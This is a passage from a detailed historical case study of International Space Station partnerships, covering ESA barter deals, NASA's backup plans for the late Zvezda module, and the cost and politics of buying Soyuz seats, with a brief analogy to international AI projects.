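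NASA protected itself by keeping the first deal small. According to *NASA-ESA Agreement on Orion Service Module is For Only One Unit*, a news report on the announcement, Europe would supply hardware for one flight, plus some spare parts. NASA would also receive the intellectual property, so American companies could build later modules if Europe dropped out. NASA had no comparable fallback for the most important Russian parts of the station.

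ESA supplied more Orion modules, but by 2025 it needed another way to pay. That October it invited bids to deliver up to 5,000 kilograms of cargo to the station by 2028. No European spacecraft could do this in time, so ESA had to let American companies bid, and Northrop Grumman's Cygnus was the most likely choice. European taxpayers would then have been paying an American company, which barter was supposed to avoid.

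ESA cancelled the call in December. European Spaceflight's *ESA Strikes New Deal with NASA for Its CSOC Commitments* reported in January 2026 that NASA had agreed to a smaller delivery requirement and would accept flights by new European cargo ships as part of the payment. European governments have funded demonstration flights by two companies, due by mid-2029. NASA plans to operate the station only until 2030, which leaves little time for regular deliveries.

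### A launch in return for two modules

Under the memoranda, Europe also had to reimburse NASA, in cash or in kind, for launching Columbus on the shuttle. Japan had to do the same for Kibō, whereas NASA launched Canada's robotics at its own expense. In October 1997 ESA agreed to pay for the Columbus launch by supplying Node 2 and Node 3, the connecting modules that NASA later named Harmony and Tranquility, as well as freezers, spare parts and software support. The nodes count as American elements even though Europe provided them.

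It was one of a series of swaps that ESA lists on its website.

| Deal | ESA supplied | ESA received |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1996 | A data management system for Zvezda | Two sets of docking equipment for its cargo ships |
| NASA, March 1997 | Laboratory equipment, including freezers | Research room before Columbus arrived, and two shuttle flights for its astronauts |
| NASA, August 1997 | A Super Guppy, an aircraft large enough to carry station modules | Shuttle transport for 450 kilograms of cargo |
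| NASA, October 1997 | Nodes 2 and 3 and other equipment | The launch of Columbus |
| Japan, November 1997 | One freezer | Twelve equipment racks |
| NASA, 2000 | One cupola, a small module with windows on all sides | Shuttle transport for five experiments mounted outside |

The exchange with Russia put a European computer system on the critical path, because the station could not do without Zvezda. *No Exchange of Funds*, a 1999 ESA article by Veldhuyzen and Grifoni, calls the exchange mainly political and strategic, but the terms were also good for Europe. ESA was already developing the computer system for Columbus, and making another copy cost considerably less than developing its own docking system would have. Buying the docking equipment for cash would have exposed ESA to unpredictable Russian prices.

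NASA changed the deal for the nodes twice. In August 2000, it asked that they take over functions from the American habitation module, the planned living quarters. In return, it agreed to buy American equipment for Node 3. This left Europe worse off on paper, but ESA accepted because there were signs that the equipment would cost far more than NASA had estimated, and NASA would now carry that risk. ESA and the Italian space agency, which managed the construction of the nodes, had to set aside more money.

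After NASA asked for further changes in 2002, the two agencies made up the difference with several small items. ESA no longer had to deliver nine crew refrigerator-freezers and a spare, only make a test unit. NASA gave ESA a credit towards astronaut training, ten lockers and ten sets of drawers.

### Cancelled hardware

The original cupola deal between ESA and NASA was for two cupolas. In September 1999, before the agencies had signed it, NASA told ESA to drop the second one. NASA still promised all the transport it had offered in exchange for two, so ESA owed NASA for a module that NASA had cancelled. NASA gave up this claim in July 2002 as part of the settlement over the nodes, in return for extra work by ESA on other hardware.

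Japan made a similar bargain. In return for the launch of its Kibō laboratory, it agreed to build the Centrifuge Accommodation Module, which the 1998 memoranda list as an American element. The module was to house a large rotor that would spin plants and small animals to imitate gravity. Researchers could then have compared them with specimens kept weightless on the same station, separating the effects of weightlessness from those of radiation or the journey. Japan had worked on the module for years when NASA cancelled it in 2005, while reducing the number of shuttle flights left for assembly. The shuttle still carried Kibō into orbit in 2008 and 2009.

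Under a barter deal, the side that cancels can still deliver what it promised, as NASA did in both cases. But it cannot give back the time and engineering effort its partner has already spent, and the partner has usually been counting on the hardware for research as well as for payment. The memoranda have no formula for such cases, so the agencies negotiate each one, and the United States normally has more to offer and less to lose.

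### What barter achieved, and what it could not do

Barter appealed to Europe mainly for political reasons, because ESA could spend its members' money on their own industry instead of sending it to Washington. ESA paid Airbus for the Super Guppy, for example, and received space on the shuttle in return. Veldhuyzen and Grifoni estimated that the deals up to 1999 had brought European industry more than 300 million euros of additional work. Barter also let ESA settle the price of a launch years in advance, when nobody could be sure what NASA would charge.

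NASA officials also valued the rule because, they told the inspector general, it "decouples" American and foreign budgets. Each legislature votes on its own contribution, and the partners don't have to agree on a joint budget every year. This was an advantage in a programme that Congress nearly cancelled in 1993. But separate budgets did not protect the partners from each other's design changes. When NASA moved functions from its habitation module into the nodes, Europeans had to find more money, although no European parliament had taken part in the decision.

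Barter also hides prices, though both sides still have to estimate them, and estimates for a shuttle launch varied widely. In 1994 GAO's price for a flight was about nine times NASA's. Congress later capped the price at $380 million per launch, but in 2001 GAO found that the true figure was closer to $759 million, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Extending the Operational Life of the International Space Station Until 2024* (2014). Depending on which figure the negotiators used, the launch of Columbus was either a bargain for Europe or a poor return for two modules. Neither side had to state a value in public. This probably made agreement easier, but it also made it harder to tell whether the deal was fair.

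ESA acknowledges on its website that barter makes each side depend on the other's schedule. The 1998 memorandum set the launch of Columbus for October 2002, but the shuttle did not deliver it until February 2008. One reason was the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, which stopped shuttle flights for more than two years. ESA had designed Columbus to travel on the shuttle and had already committed to building the nodes, so it could do little but wait.

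The most serious weakness of barter is that each partner must be able to pay for its own contribution. Reducing a partner's share of the station might work if it is late in paying common costs, but that does not supply a missing module. In the mid-1990s, Russian factories could build what the station needed, but the Russian government could not pay them.

### Zarya

The United States dealt with this problem for one module, Zarya, by buying it. NASA had wanted this space tug from Russia since before Russia became a partner. It had its own engines, guidance, solar panels and storage space, and would power and steer the first pieces of the station until Zvezda arrived. A Russian company built Zarya with American money, and a Russian Proton rocket launched it in November 1998.

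Rights under Article 9 go to the partner that provides an element, wherever it is built. Zarya therefore counts as an American contribution, and would have stayed American if Russia had left the partnership.

The purchase also meant that the first launch no longer depended on the Russian state budget. In January 1998 the partners planned to launch Zarya that June and Zvezda, which Russia was to pay for, in December. Zarya launched five months late and Zvezda nineteen. Zvezda's delay came mostly from a lack of Russian government money, and NASA eventually paid for some Russian work to help finish it. The comparison is weak because it covers only two modules, especially as Zvezda had to support a crew and was harder to finish.

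Ownership gave NASA better information too. By 2014 NASA had certified Zarya, together with the US segment, as fit to operate until 2020. Russian officials had said they saw no major problems with the modules Russia owned, but the inspector general found that NASA had received no written analysis.

NASA bought Zarya, the module that started the station's construction, but the United States still depends on Russia to operate it and supply its spare parts. Russia still had to pay for Zvezda, the module that would let a crew stay on board.

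### Other cash payments

Most of the other cash that changed hands between the partners also went to Russia. NASA paid for the use of Mir and, after the shuttle retired, bought seats on Soyuz. The inspector general wrote in 2016 that payments between partners had otherwise been very rare. Since 2022 NASA and Roscosmos have exchanged crew seats without payment.

ESA liked barter because it avoided paying non-members, but even ESA bought flights from Russia. Its astronauts had no regular share of crew time until Columbus was in orbit, and in 2001 it signed an agreement that allowed it to buy places on Soyuz until 2006. Some were for visits of about a week and others for stays of several months. Each flight needed its own contract, and Russia could offer the place to another customer if ESA did not accept the terms. A spare seat was one of the few things Russia could sell quickly. ESA got a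 flight and some time for experiments, but no lasting share of the station.

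## The late Zvezda module and the American backup plans

Zvezda was the first major part of the station that Russia had to pay for from its own budget. No crew could move in until it arrived, and the two modules due to launch before it, Zarya and Unity, could not wait indefinitely. Zarya had engines and fuel but was designed to work on its own for only 16½ months, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Acquisition of the Space Station Propulsion Module* (2001). Visiting shuttles could raise the orbit only while docked, and once Zarya ran out of fuel both modules would eventually fall. Zvezda had engines that Progress ships could refuel. The American laboratory had no engines, so it could not take Zvezda's place in the launch sequence.

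### Slipping launch dates

The partners first planned to launch Zvezda in April 1998, according to RussianSpaceWeb, a site on the history of Russian spaceflight. By late 1995 NASA was worried that the Russian government was not funding the work steadily. The government repeatedly promised to solve the problem, but the US General Accounting Office (GAO) saw mounting evidence that it was not doing so. In the autumn of 1996, about a year and a half before the planned launch, Russia formally told NASA that it would miss the date.

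The Los Angeles Times' *Russian Woes May Delay Work on Space Station* reported that Khrunichev, the Moscow company building Zvezda, was about eight months behind schedule in early 1997 because the Russian government was holding back funds. Khrunichev was also building the Zarya module for the United States, which paid for its work, while the Russian government often did not.

In May 1997 the partners moved Zvezda's launch to December 1998, and the January 1998 memoranda recorded that date. The partners also delayed Zarya's launch from November 1997 to June 1998, which shortened the time it would have to wait in orbit.

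NASA had asked outside experts led by Jay Chabrow to check the station's costs and schedule. In April 1998 the NASA Advisory Council's *Report of the Cost Assessment and Validation Task Force* (1998) predicted that Zvezda would slip by at least another four months. Russia had still not paid about $45 million of its 1997 funding, and Chabrow's group saw no firm sign of money for 1998. By May the Russian government was more than $340 million behind on payments for the module and had stopped paying its space workers, according to Energy Daily (1998).

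In August 1999 GAO gave Zvezda's launch date as November. The launch was then delayed again, partly for lack of money and partly because the Proton rocket that was to carry the module had failed in July and failed again in October. Russia had to correct the fault before launching Zvezda, which flew in July 2000, 27 months after the original date.

### The three steps of 1997

NASA responded to the Russian notice with a three-step plan. GAO described it to a Senate subcommittee in June 1997 and explained it in more detail that September.

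| Step | When NASA would take it | Main measures | Estimate in 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Immediately | Accept an eight-month delay; build an Interim Control Module and modify Zarya in case Zvezda slipped by up to another year | $250 million for hardware, or $300 million with reserves |
| 2 | If Zvezda slipped further or never came | Build permanent American propulsion and fit out the US laboratory as living quarters | $750 million |
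| 3 | If Russia left the partnership | Take over Russia's resupply, reboost and lifeboat duties with the other partners | No official figure, but billions |

The Interim Control Module was a spacecraft that the US Naval Research Laboratory had designed and flown on an earlier mission. A shuttle would take it to the station, according to the laboratory's *NRL Revamping Control Module for NASA Space Station* (1997). It held about five tonnes of fuel, as much as two and a half Progress ships could deliver, and could steer the station and raise its orbit for at least a year. With this module alone, NASA could keep the first modules in orbit without Zvezda, but a crew could not move in because it had no living quarters.

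NASA took the $300 million from its other programmes, with nearly all of the first $200 million coming from the shuttle. It counted the money outside the $17.4 billion limit on the station's cost. GAO pointed out that NASA had earlier claimed that Russian participation helped the programme's cost and schedule, and now wanted to leave out the harm. The later completion date would also cancel most or all of the $1.6 billion that NASA had expected to save by finishing assembly early with Russian help.

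### Paying Russia to finish the work

Chabrow's group called Russian delay the main threat to the programme and wanted NASA to fund more than just the Interim Control Module. That summer NASA proposed to the White House paying Russia to get Zvezda launched, modifying the shuttles to do more of the reboosting, and starting work on an American propulsion module. James Sensenbrenner, who chaired the House science committee, estimated the cost at roughly $510 million. The White House agreed to the shuttle changes but declined for the time being to fund the propulsion module.

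Jacob Lew, the new director of the White House budget office, defended the decision on 5 August. According to the transcript in the House Committee on Science's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Spaceflight, Part IV* (1998), he said that waiting had worked before. In 1995 NASA had studied American backups for Zvezda that would have cost $500 million to $750 million, decided against them, and later found a cheaper solution. *Science Committee Hears Administration Plans for Space Station* (1998), from the American Institute of Physics's FYI, reports that committee members attacked this "wait-and-see" attitude. Twelve days after the hearing, Russia devalued the rouble and defaulted on much of its domestic debt.

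By October NASA had started the propulsion module project and agreed to pay the Russian Space Agency $60 million at once. AIP reported that NASA planned to spend another $40 million over the following year and up to $150 million in each of the next three. In return for the $60 million, NASA received 4,000 hours of cosmonauts' time for American research and two cubic metres of storage in the Russian segment. The agencies priced the time at about $11,000 an hour, based on the 1994 rate for Mir. At that rate the hours came to about $44 million, which left $16 million for the storage. That was a high price even for storage in orbit, and the main purpose of the deal was clearly to get the Russian hardware finished.

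Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, criticised NASA for not dealing directly with the Russian companies. Daniel Goldin, NASA's head, replied that only the Russian agency could sell crew time and storage. NASA officials then checked Russian purchase orders and payment records and told GAO they had found no sign that the money had gone elsewhere, though GAO did not check this itself.

In February 1999 Goldin made further payments conditional on a NASA review of progress on Zvezda, Russia's other hardware and launches, and its plans for Mir. Russia was keeping the old station in orbit longer than NASA wanted, and NASA doubted that Russia could supply two stations at once.

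### What the $1.2 billion covered

By 1999 NASA put the cost of protecting the station against Russian failures at about $1.2 billion. GAO's August report lists the main items.

| Item | Estimate, millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Interim Control Module and changes to Zarya | 261 |
| American propulsion module | 540 |
| Shuttle changes for reboost | 90 |
| Carriers for dry cargo on the shuttle | 100 |
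| Payment to the Russian agency, 1998 | 60 |
| Planned payment to the Russian agency, 1999 | 100 |
| **Sum of these items** | **1,151** |

Russia would receive about a seventh of this. Goldin had named the same $1.2 billion total in October 1998, but said then that half of it would buy Russian goods and services. The plan had shifted from paying Russia towards replacing some of what it supplied. The list omits the living quarters that the 1997 version of step 2 had included, so even the larger plan would not have given the first crew somewhere to live without Zvezda.

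NASA took $110 million from the station's research budget to help pay for the plan. It intended to return the money later, but expected the transfer to delay some experiments.

The $1.2 billion also left out the cost of running the whole programme for longer. The estimate for developing the station rose from $17.4 billion to $21.9 billion by May 1998, and to between $24 billion and $26 billion by August 1999. NASA attributed the latest increase to schedule slips and Russian manufacturing delays. American problems also contributed. By March 1999 Boeing, the main contractor, expected to exceed its budget by $986 million, and Chabrow's group had found that the US laboratory was several months late. No published figure separates Russia's share of the delay from Boeing's.

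### The argument over the critical path

Sensenbrenner had been warning about Russia for years. In April 1997, when NASA announced the delay, he opened a hearing with "I told you so" and listed eight occasions on which he said Russia had not kept its commitments. He was still open to Russian participation, but he wanted the Russian government off the critical path and thought NASA should have arranged this three years earlier. FYI's *Key Member of Congress Draws the Line on the Space Station* (1997) reports his statement.

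By October 1998, Sensenbrenner was also objecting that the administration wanted to pay Russia to finish Zvezda. It had already persuaded his committee to support the Interim Control Module as an "insurance policy" against a late Zvezda, he said in the House Committee on Science's *Sensenbrenner Rebukes Administration for Space Station Failures* (1998). He argued that taxpayers would be covering the cost of a mistake while NASA went on treating Russia as an equal partner.

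Goldin answered that paying Russia was the quickest and cheapest way to get the station built. Chabrow agreed, although his own group had called Russia the main threat. FYI's *Two House Science Committee Hearings on NASA Issues* (1998) reports his testimony that the payments were "significantly cheaper than doing it without the Russians", because NASA could not yet do the work itself.

The witnesses disagreed more about whether money would be enough. Chabrow thought the Russians needed only money, since whenever they were paid they had stayed within budget and worked at least as well as American firms. James Oberg, the engineer who had criticised the Mir missions, argued in his *Opening Statement* (1998) that temporary conditions were not the cause of Russia's failures. He and Judyth Twigg, a political scientist, worried that skilled people were leaving and factories were decaying. Even so,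 Oberg accepted that buying from Russia might be the best choice for the time being.

Zvezda's success supports Chabrow's view, at least for this module. NASA also had the stronger case in October 1998, when $60 million could help finish a nearly complete module and no American replacement for its living quarters existed. Sensenbrenner had the stronger case about the years before. GAO reported in 2001 that NASA had been studying other sources of propulsion since shortly after Russia joined. The agency had looked at existing designs and hardware, and its centre in Alabama studied the station's propulsion needs in 1995, but NASA had not started building a backup by the time Russia gave notice.

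### Zvezda flies with known defects

The need for Zvezda also affected how strictly NASA could apply its safety rules. The module did not meet the station's standard for protection against orbital debris, and NASA expected the extra shielding about three and a half years after launch. Zvezda was not certified to keep working if it lost its air, its windows had two layers instead of the four in American designs, and it was noisy enough to risk damaging the crew's hearing.

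NASA decided to grant Zvezda a waiver and make the repairs in orbit, because repairing it before launch would have delayed the first crew still further. It estimated a less than 10 percent chance that debris would pierce the module before the shielding arrived. Some of the features covered by the waiver came from Mir, and the Russians considered Mir's long service proof that they were sound. But the new station would have about eight times Mir's surface area, so debris was more likely to hit it.

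### What became of the backups

Zvezda docked on 25 July 2000, and a Progress ship refuelled it two weeks later. NASA gave up both of its main backups within eight months.

The Interim Control Module was the first American backup that NASA shelved. NASA had estimated its cost at $100 million, then $113 million, and by 2000 the figure was $210 million, according to Flight International. NASA had planned to launch the module in 2001 even if Zvezda worked, but in October 2000 it decided to store it unfinished, which saved about $100 million. *NASA Puts One Space Station Propulsion Vehicle on Ice* (Cowing, 2000) reported the decision and noted that work on the propulsion module was continuing.

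That project was already in trouble. In 1998 Boeing had offered to build a module for about $330 million that would stay in orbit for 12 years and take on spare fuel from visiting shuttles. NASA accepted the design before settling the technical requirements because it thought it would need the module by early 2002 if Zvezda never arrived. Reviewers then found that the tunnel for crew and cargo was too narrow and that much of the shuttle hardware Boeing planned to reuse would not last 12 years. The refuelling equipment would also have added about 1,500 pounds (680 kilograms) to each shuttle.

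The American propulsion module failed its first design review in December 1999. By April 2000 Boeing's estimate had reached $744 million and the launch had slipped from August 2002 to July 2004. NASA stopped work in July, having spent about $125 million, including some $28 million on things the station could still use. NASA told GAO that the urgency had made this approach necessary, but GAO thought proper planning would have revealed the problems earlier.

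A second design used a safer fuel, but the module would have had to return to Earth for refuelling about once a year, leaving the station without it for six months each time. It would also have sat at the wrong end of the station, so controllers would have had to turn the station around before using it to raise the orbit. The inspector general put its lifetime cost at $1.56 billion. Spaceflight Now reported that NASA cancelled it in March 2001, after the new Bush administration moved its funding to cover cost overruns elsewhere on the station.

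In 1999, GAO recommended that NASA finish a broader contingency plan for the late delivery or loss of any critical hardware before Zvezda's launch. NASA wrote one, but GAO reported that the partners had still not fully approved it after Zvezda was in orbit.

### When to buy insurance

NASA began the Interim Control Module at the end of 1996, within months of Russia's formal notice. It was still unfinished in 2000, when NASA told Congress that it could be ready in December if Zvezda failed. By December Zarya would have been in orbit for 25 months, and its design life had run out in April. NASA may have let the backup's schedule slip because Zvezda's was slipping too. If the Proton carrying Zvezda had failed in July, Zarya would have had to keep operating for at least another five months, with only visiting shuttles to help.

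NASA had created that deadline itself by launching Zarya in November 1998, before either Zvezda or the backup was ready. Oberg had told Congress the month before that this would be "the longest Hail Mary pass in history", a reference to a desperate last-minute throw in American football. The backup needed to be ready before Zarya's launch, because NASA could not bring the modules back to wait for it. If it took four years to build, NASA would have had to start in late 1994, a year after Russia accepted the invitation.

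The request for money came at a bad time, because Russia had not yet missed Zvezda's launch date and the administration was presenting the partnership as a way to save money. A backup for a partner's contribution has to be funded early, when there is little evidence that it is needed and funding it may look like distrust. If the project waits for the partner to fail, there may not be enough time left to build the replacement.

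Lew replied that money spent on a backup early would have been wasted, and he turned out to be right. NASA avoided spending at least $500 million in 1995, and Zvezda worked. But the saving depended on Zarya lasting longer than its makers had planned and on the success of a rocket that had failed twice in the year before it launched Zvezda, so the outcome is weak evidence that waiting was the better decision.

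A backup is also hard to keep ready once the partner has delivered its part. NASA said it could finish the stored control module in about 24 months if needed. The Naval Research Laboratory expected the work to take longer because it would first have to reassemble the team.

The cheapest protection was to keep paying Russia. The inspector general reported that the station would need about seven tonnes of fuel a year on average, and a Progress carrying two tonnes might cost $20 million to $30 million, including the launch. On those figures, a year's fuel would cost $70 million to $105 million, while the second propulsion module would have cost about $260 million for each of its six years in orbit. But a law Congress passed in 2000 to discourage Russian arms sales to Iran restricted such purchases, and NASA said it could not buy the ships. The inspector general thought an exception for maintaining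 Zvezda might allow the purchase.

Paying a partner helps only if it wants to deliver and cannot afford to. To guard against a partner that refused, NASA needed its own engines to keep the station in orbit, and after March 2001 it had only the shuttle's. If Russian deliveries stopped for a long time, NASA planned to use about a year's fuel already stored in the Russian segment, then shuttle reboosts, then European cargo ships from late 2004 or early 2005. But the loss of Columbia in 2003 grounded the shuttle, and the first European cargo ship did not fly until 2008. In the meantime, the station stayed in orbit because Russia kept sending Progress ships.

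## Reliance on Soyuz to carry crews, 2011–2020

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. NASA grounded the other shuttles, and until July 2005 Soyuz was the only ship that could take anyone to the station. In May 2003 the three men living there came home in the Soyuz that served as their lifeboat. The partners then cut the resident crew to one American and one Russian, because Progress ships alone could not bring enough supplies for three.

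NASA paid nothing for these flights because, under a 1996 barter deal called the Balance Agreement, Russia owed it 11 Soyuz ships for carrying and rescuing crews in return for services from NASA. Smith and Squassoni (2005) told Congress in *The International Space Station and the Iran Nonproliferation Act (INA)* that the last of the 11 went up in October 2005 and was due back in April 2006. Russian officials had said repeatedly that there would be no more free seats after that.

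### Retiring the shuttle

In January 2004, while the shuttles were still grounded, President George W. Bush announced that NASA would retire them in 2010, once they had finished assembling the station. A new ship, meant mainly for the Moon, would follow by 2014. The plan therefore included a gap of up to four years in which NASA would have no crewed ship of its own. NASA hoped to have the new ship ready by 2012, but by 2008 the date had moved to 2015 or 2016. The Obama administration later cancelled the Moon programme but kept its capsule, Orion.

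Americans already needed Soyuz as a lifeboat, and once the shuttle retired they also needed it to travel to the station. The last shuttle flew in July 2011, but NASA had relied on Russia alone to exchange resident crews since late 2009, according to The Moscow Times' *Russians Hike Price for Space Flights* (2011).

NASA also had to buy Soyuz seats for European, Japanese and Canadian astronauts, because the 1998 agreement obliges the United States to carry them. The governments had signed it expecting the shuttle to fly for as long as the station did, as SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Signs New Contract with Roscosmos For ISS Crew Launches* points out.

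### The ban on paying Russia

The Iran Nonproliferation Act, which Congress passed unanimously in 2000, was an obstacle to buying Soyuz seats. The United States had invited Russia to join the station partly to bring it under the rules on missile exports. But by the late 1990s Russian organisations were helping Iran's missile programme, and James Sensenbrenner said that some of them belonged to the Russian Space Agency.

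Section 6 of the act barred the US government from making "extraordinary payments" for the station to the Russian space agency, bodies it controlled or any other part of the Russian government. The president could lift the ban by certifying that Russia opposed the spread of such weapons to Iran and was making a sustained effort to prevent it, and that the space agency and its companies had made no such transfers for at least a year. Neither President Clinton nor President Bush made that certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extending NASA's Exemption from the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act* (2008).

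The ban covered payments in kind as well as cash, so NASA could not avoid it by barter. It exempted payments due under agreements in force on 1 January 1999, and payments for maintaining Zvezda or saving the crew from imminent danger. None of these exemptions would cover regular seats after April 2006.

The Bush administration asked Congress to relax the ban in July 2005. Some people worried that Russia, as the only supplier, would charge exorbitant prices, or that NASA would be less driven to build a new ship if it could always buy a seat. Others objected to rewarding Russia while the State Department was still reporting Russian help to Iran's missile programme. Dana Rohrabacher, who had helped to draft the ban, told a hearing that it "has not worked". In November Congress allowed station payments until 1 January 2012 and required that the flights also take place by then.

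That deadline soon became a problem because Russia needed about three years to build a Soyuz. To fly astronauts in 2012, NASA had to place its orders in 2008, and its head, Michael Griffin, asked Congress for a longer exemption that April. In August Russia went to war with Georgia. President Bush withdrew a nuclear cooperation agreement with Russia from Congress on 8 September, but on 30 September he signed a law extending the station exemption to July 2016. In January 2013 Congress extended it again, to the end of 2020.

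Congress set aside its own sanction three times, once within weeks of a war, and Russia did not have to threaten anything. If Rohrabacher was right that the ban had achieved little, the United States gave up little. But it could no longer use the station to pressure Russia.

### What the seats cost

The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program* (2016) lists, by year of launch, the seats that NASA bought. The last column shows the average cost per seat.

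| Launch year | Seats | Total cost, millions of dollars | Average per seat, millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2 | 50.2 | 25.1 |
| 2007 | 1 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| 2008 | 1 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| 2009 | 6 | 151.0 | 25.2 |
| 2010 | 6 | 158.6 | 26.4 |
| 2011 | 6 | 224.4 | 37.4 |
| 2012 | 6 | 306.0 | 51.0 |
| 2013 | 6 | 335.1 | 55.8 |
| 2014 | 6 | 361.9 | 60.3 |
| 2015 | 6 | 364.9 | 60.8 |
| 2016 | 6 | 424.0 | 70.7 |
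| 2017 | 5 | 381.6 | 76.3 |
| 2018 | 7 | 567.5 | 81.1 |
| **Total** | **64** | **3,368.8** | **52.6** |

By July 2019 NASA had bought 70 Soyuz seats for about $3.9 billion, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019). Prices ranged from $21.3 million to $86 million per seat. NASA bought one more seat in 2020 for Kate Rubins, who flew that October.

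### Why the price rose

NASA usually attributed the price increases to inflation in Russia. In remarks reproduced in a NASA news summary, its station manager, Mike Suffredini, called the original price "very fair" and said that the only increases since then had been for Russian inflation. The figures are consistent with this for most of the period. SatNews' *Soyuz Ferrying Function Requires More Millions* (2009) reported that a Russian official had announced a price of $51 million "with adjustment for inflation" in May 2009, and the contract of August 2015 set the price at $81.9 million. This was a rise of about 8 percent a year, close to the rate of Russian consumer price inflation.

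NASA paid for Soyuz seats in dollars. Between early 2014 and August 2015 the rouble lost nearly half its value against the dollar, so the dollar cost of building a Soyuz in Russia must have fallen sharply. NASA still paid 7 percent more per seat in the 2015 contract than in the previous one. Inflation cannot explain that increase. Russia could keep the gain because NASA had no other supplier.

Inflation does not explain the biggest jump either. The price of a seat rose from $28 million for launches in the first half of 2011 to $43 million in the second half, and to $51 million in 2012. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Efforts to Maximize Research on the International Space Station* (2013) reported the explanation from NASA's station office that the end of the shuttle had increased demand for seats and Russia had to modernise its factories to meet it. Similarly, a NASA spokesman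 said in The Moscow Times' *Cost of U.S. Astronauts' Ride on Russian Rockets Soars* that Russia had to build more capsules. Yet NASA was already buying six seats a year in 2009 and was still buying six in 2012, though Russia may have needed to invest to keep up that rate.

Changes in what NASA received explain little of the rise in seat prices. The price always covered much more than the ride. NASA announced that its March 2011 contract covered training, launch, landing and rescue for stays of about six months, and that each astronaut could take up 50 kilograms of cargo and bring back 17. In 2013 it described much the same package at a higher price. The early seats were cheap for what they included. In 2007 NASA paid $21.8 million for a seat, only slightly more than the $20 million Dennis Tito had paid for a trip of about a week in 2001.

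If the average price had risen by 8 percent a year from its 2010 level, the 42 seats launched from 2012 to 2018 would have cost about $1.65 billion instead of $2.74 billion. The difference of roughly $1.1 billion is a fair estimate of what the price jump cost NASA. Part of it paid for factories, part corrected a price that had been too low, and the rest was the extra amount a sole supplier could charge. Nobody outside the negotiations can say how large each part was.

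Russia probably could have charged more. When the price reached $55.8 million, Aviation Week's *Russia Sets 9 Percent Hike In Soyuz Seat Price For NASA* called the increase "surprisingly small" given the coming monopoly. The closest thing to a competing offer came from Boeing in 2017. Boeing had received Soyuz seats from their manufacturer, Energia, to settle a dispute over a failed business that launched rockets from a platform at sea. It sold NASA five of them for $74.7 million each, according to Fortune (2017), while NASA was paying Russia about $82 million. That suggests a modest markup, and Boeing had few other customers for the seats.

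### Why the American ships came late

In 2010 NASA began paying American companies to develop ships that would carry crews as a commercial service. It expected the first regular flight in 2015. In the programme's early years, Congress gave it much less money than the president requested.

| Fiscal year | Requested, millions of dollars | Appropriated, millions of dollars | Share of request |
|---|---|---|---|
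| 2011 | 500 | 321 | 64% |
| 2012 | 850 | 397 | 47% |
| 2013 | 830 | 525 | 63% |
| 2014 | 821 | 696 | 85% |
| 2015 | 848 | 805 | 95% |
| 2016 | 1,244 | 1,244 | 100% |

From 2011 to 2013 the commercial crew programme received 57 percent of the president's annual requests, a shortfall of $1.1 billion. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of the Commercial Crew Program* (2013) gives 38 percent for the same period because it measures against the original plan, which called for $1.4 billion in each of 2012 and 2013. NASA moved the first flight to 2017.

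Charles Bolden, who headed NASA under President Obama, blamed Congress each time he bought more Soyuz seats. In April 2013 he said that with full funding NASA "would not have been forced" to sign its latest contract with Russia, SpaceNews reported. In August 2015 he wrote to Congress that American ships could have been flying that year, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Extends Contract for Russian Transport to ISS*. Members of Congress complained that they could not tell how much money NASA needed because it had not estimated what the programme would cost over its whole life. The inspector general thought this complaint had some merit.

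Bolden's argument holds for the slip from 2015 to 2017 but not for the next three years. In September 2014 NASA signed fixed-price contracts worth $6.8 billion with Boeing and SpaceX. By 2016 the NASA Office of Inspector General found that technical problems had replaced money as the main cause of delay. Boeing's Starliner capsule had problems with its weight and with vibration during launch. SpaceX changed its Crew Dragon to land in the sea instead of on the ground. NASA aimed to review each company's safety reports within eight weeks, but the companies said a review could take six months. In June 2018 a Starliner engine test ended in a fuel leak and a fire, and in April 2019 a Crew Dragon exploded on a test stand. Both companies also struggled with parachutes.

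The 2017 and 2018 seats cost $949 million, not much less than the $1.1 billion Congress had withheld. The inspector general estimated that NASA could have avoided close to $1 billion of payments to Russia by meeting its 2015 target. NASA might still have missed that target with full funding, given how many problems engineers found later.

Soyuz became the only way for crews to reach the station because of US decisions, not the 1998 agreement. A president retired the shuttle, and Congress then underfunded its replacement for several years. A government leading a shared AI project could also lose an essential capability through its own decisions, long after negotiating terms that seemed to protect it.

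### Crimea and the trampoline

In March 2014 Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine. The United States imposed sanctions on Russian officials, including Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister responsible for the space industry. In early April NASA suspended most contact with the Russian government but exempted the station, and that month it ordered six more Soyuz seats at $76.3 million each.

At the end of April, after the United States tightened controls on high-technology exports to Russia, Rogozin suggested on Twitter that the Americans use a trampoline to get their astronauts to the station. In May he said that Russia would not agree to the American proposal to keep the station going after 2020 and would stop selling rocket engines for American military launches.

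Russia carried out none of this. On 28 May a Soyuz took off with the American Reid Wiseman and the German Alexander Gerst aboard. Russia provided all six seats that NASA had bought for that year, and all six for each of the next two years. It also continued to deliver the engines, and in early 2015 its space agency agreed to keep using the station until 2024.

Russia had good reasons to keep carrying American astronauts. The 2014 seats alone were worth $362 million, and their value in roubles rose as the currency fell. The Russian segment also relied on American power, gyroscopes and communications, so forcing the Americans off the station would have endangered Russia's own crew. Refusing to fly them would have given Congress a strong argument for funding American ships. Congress's appropriations did come much closer to NASA's requests after Russia annexed Crimea, but the signing of the Boeing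 and SpaceX contracts in September 2014 may explain this just as well.

The remark does not appear to have won Russia any concessions. The United States widened its sanctions in July and again in September. It continued to spare the station, as it had in 2008, but it had its own reasons, including the allies' laboratories and the money it had already spent. Dependence on Soyuz seems to have limited which sanctions American officials would consider, without giving Russia a way to make them lift any. The test was also mild, since Russia was earning money from the arrangement and could lose it by refusing to carry crews. The war that began in 2022 put the partnership under much greater strain.

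### The launch abort of October 2018

The more immediate danger turned out to be technical. On 11 October 2018 a Soyuz took off from Baikonur carrying the Russian Alexey Ovchinin and the American Nick Hague. About two minutes into the flight, one of the rocket's four side boosters failed to separate cleanly and struck the central stage. The escape system pulled the capsule clear, and both men landed safely in Kazakhstan after a steep descent.

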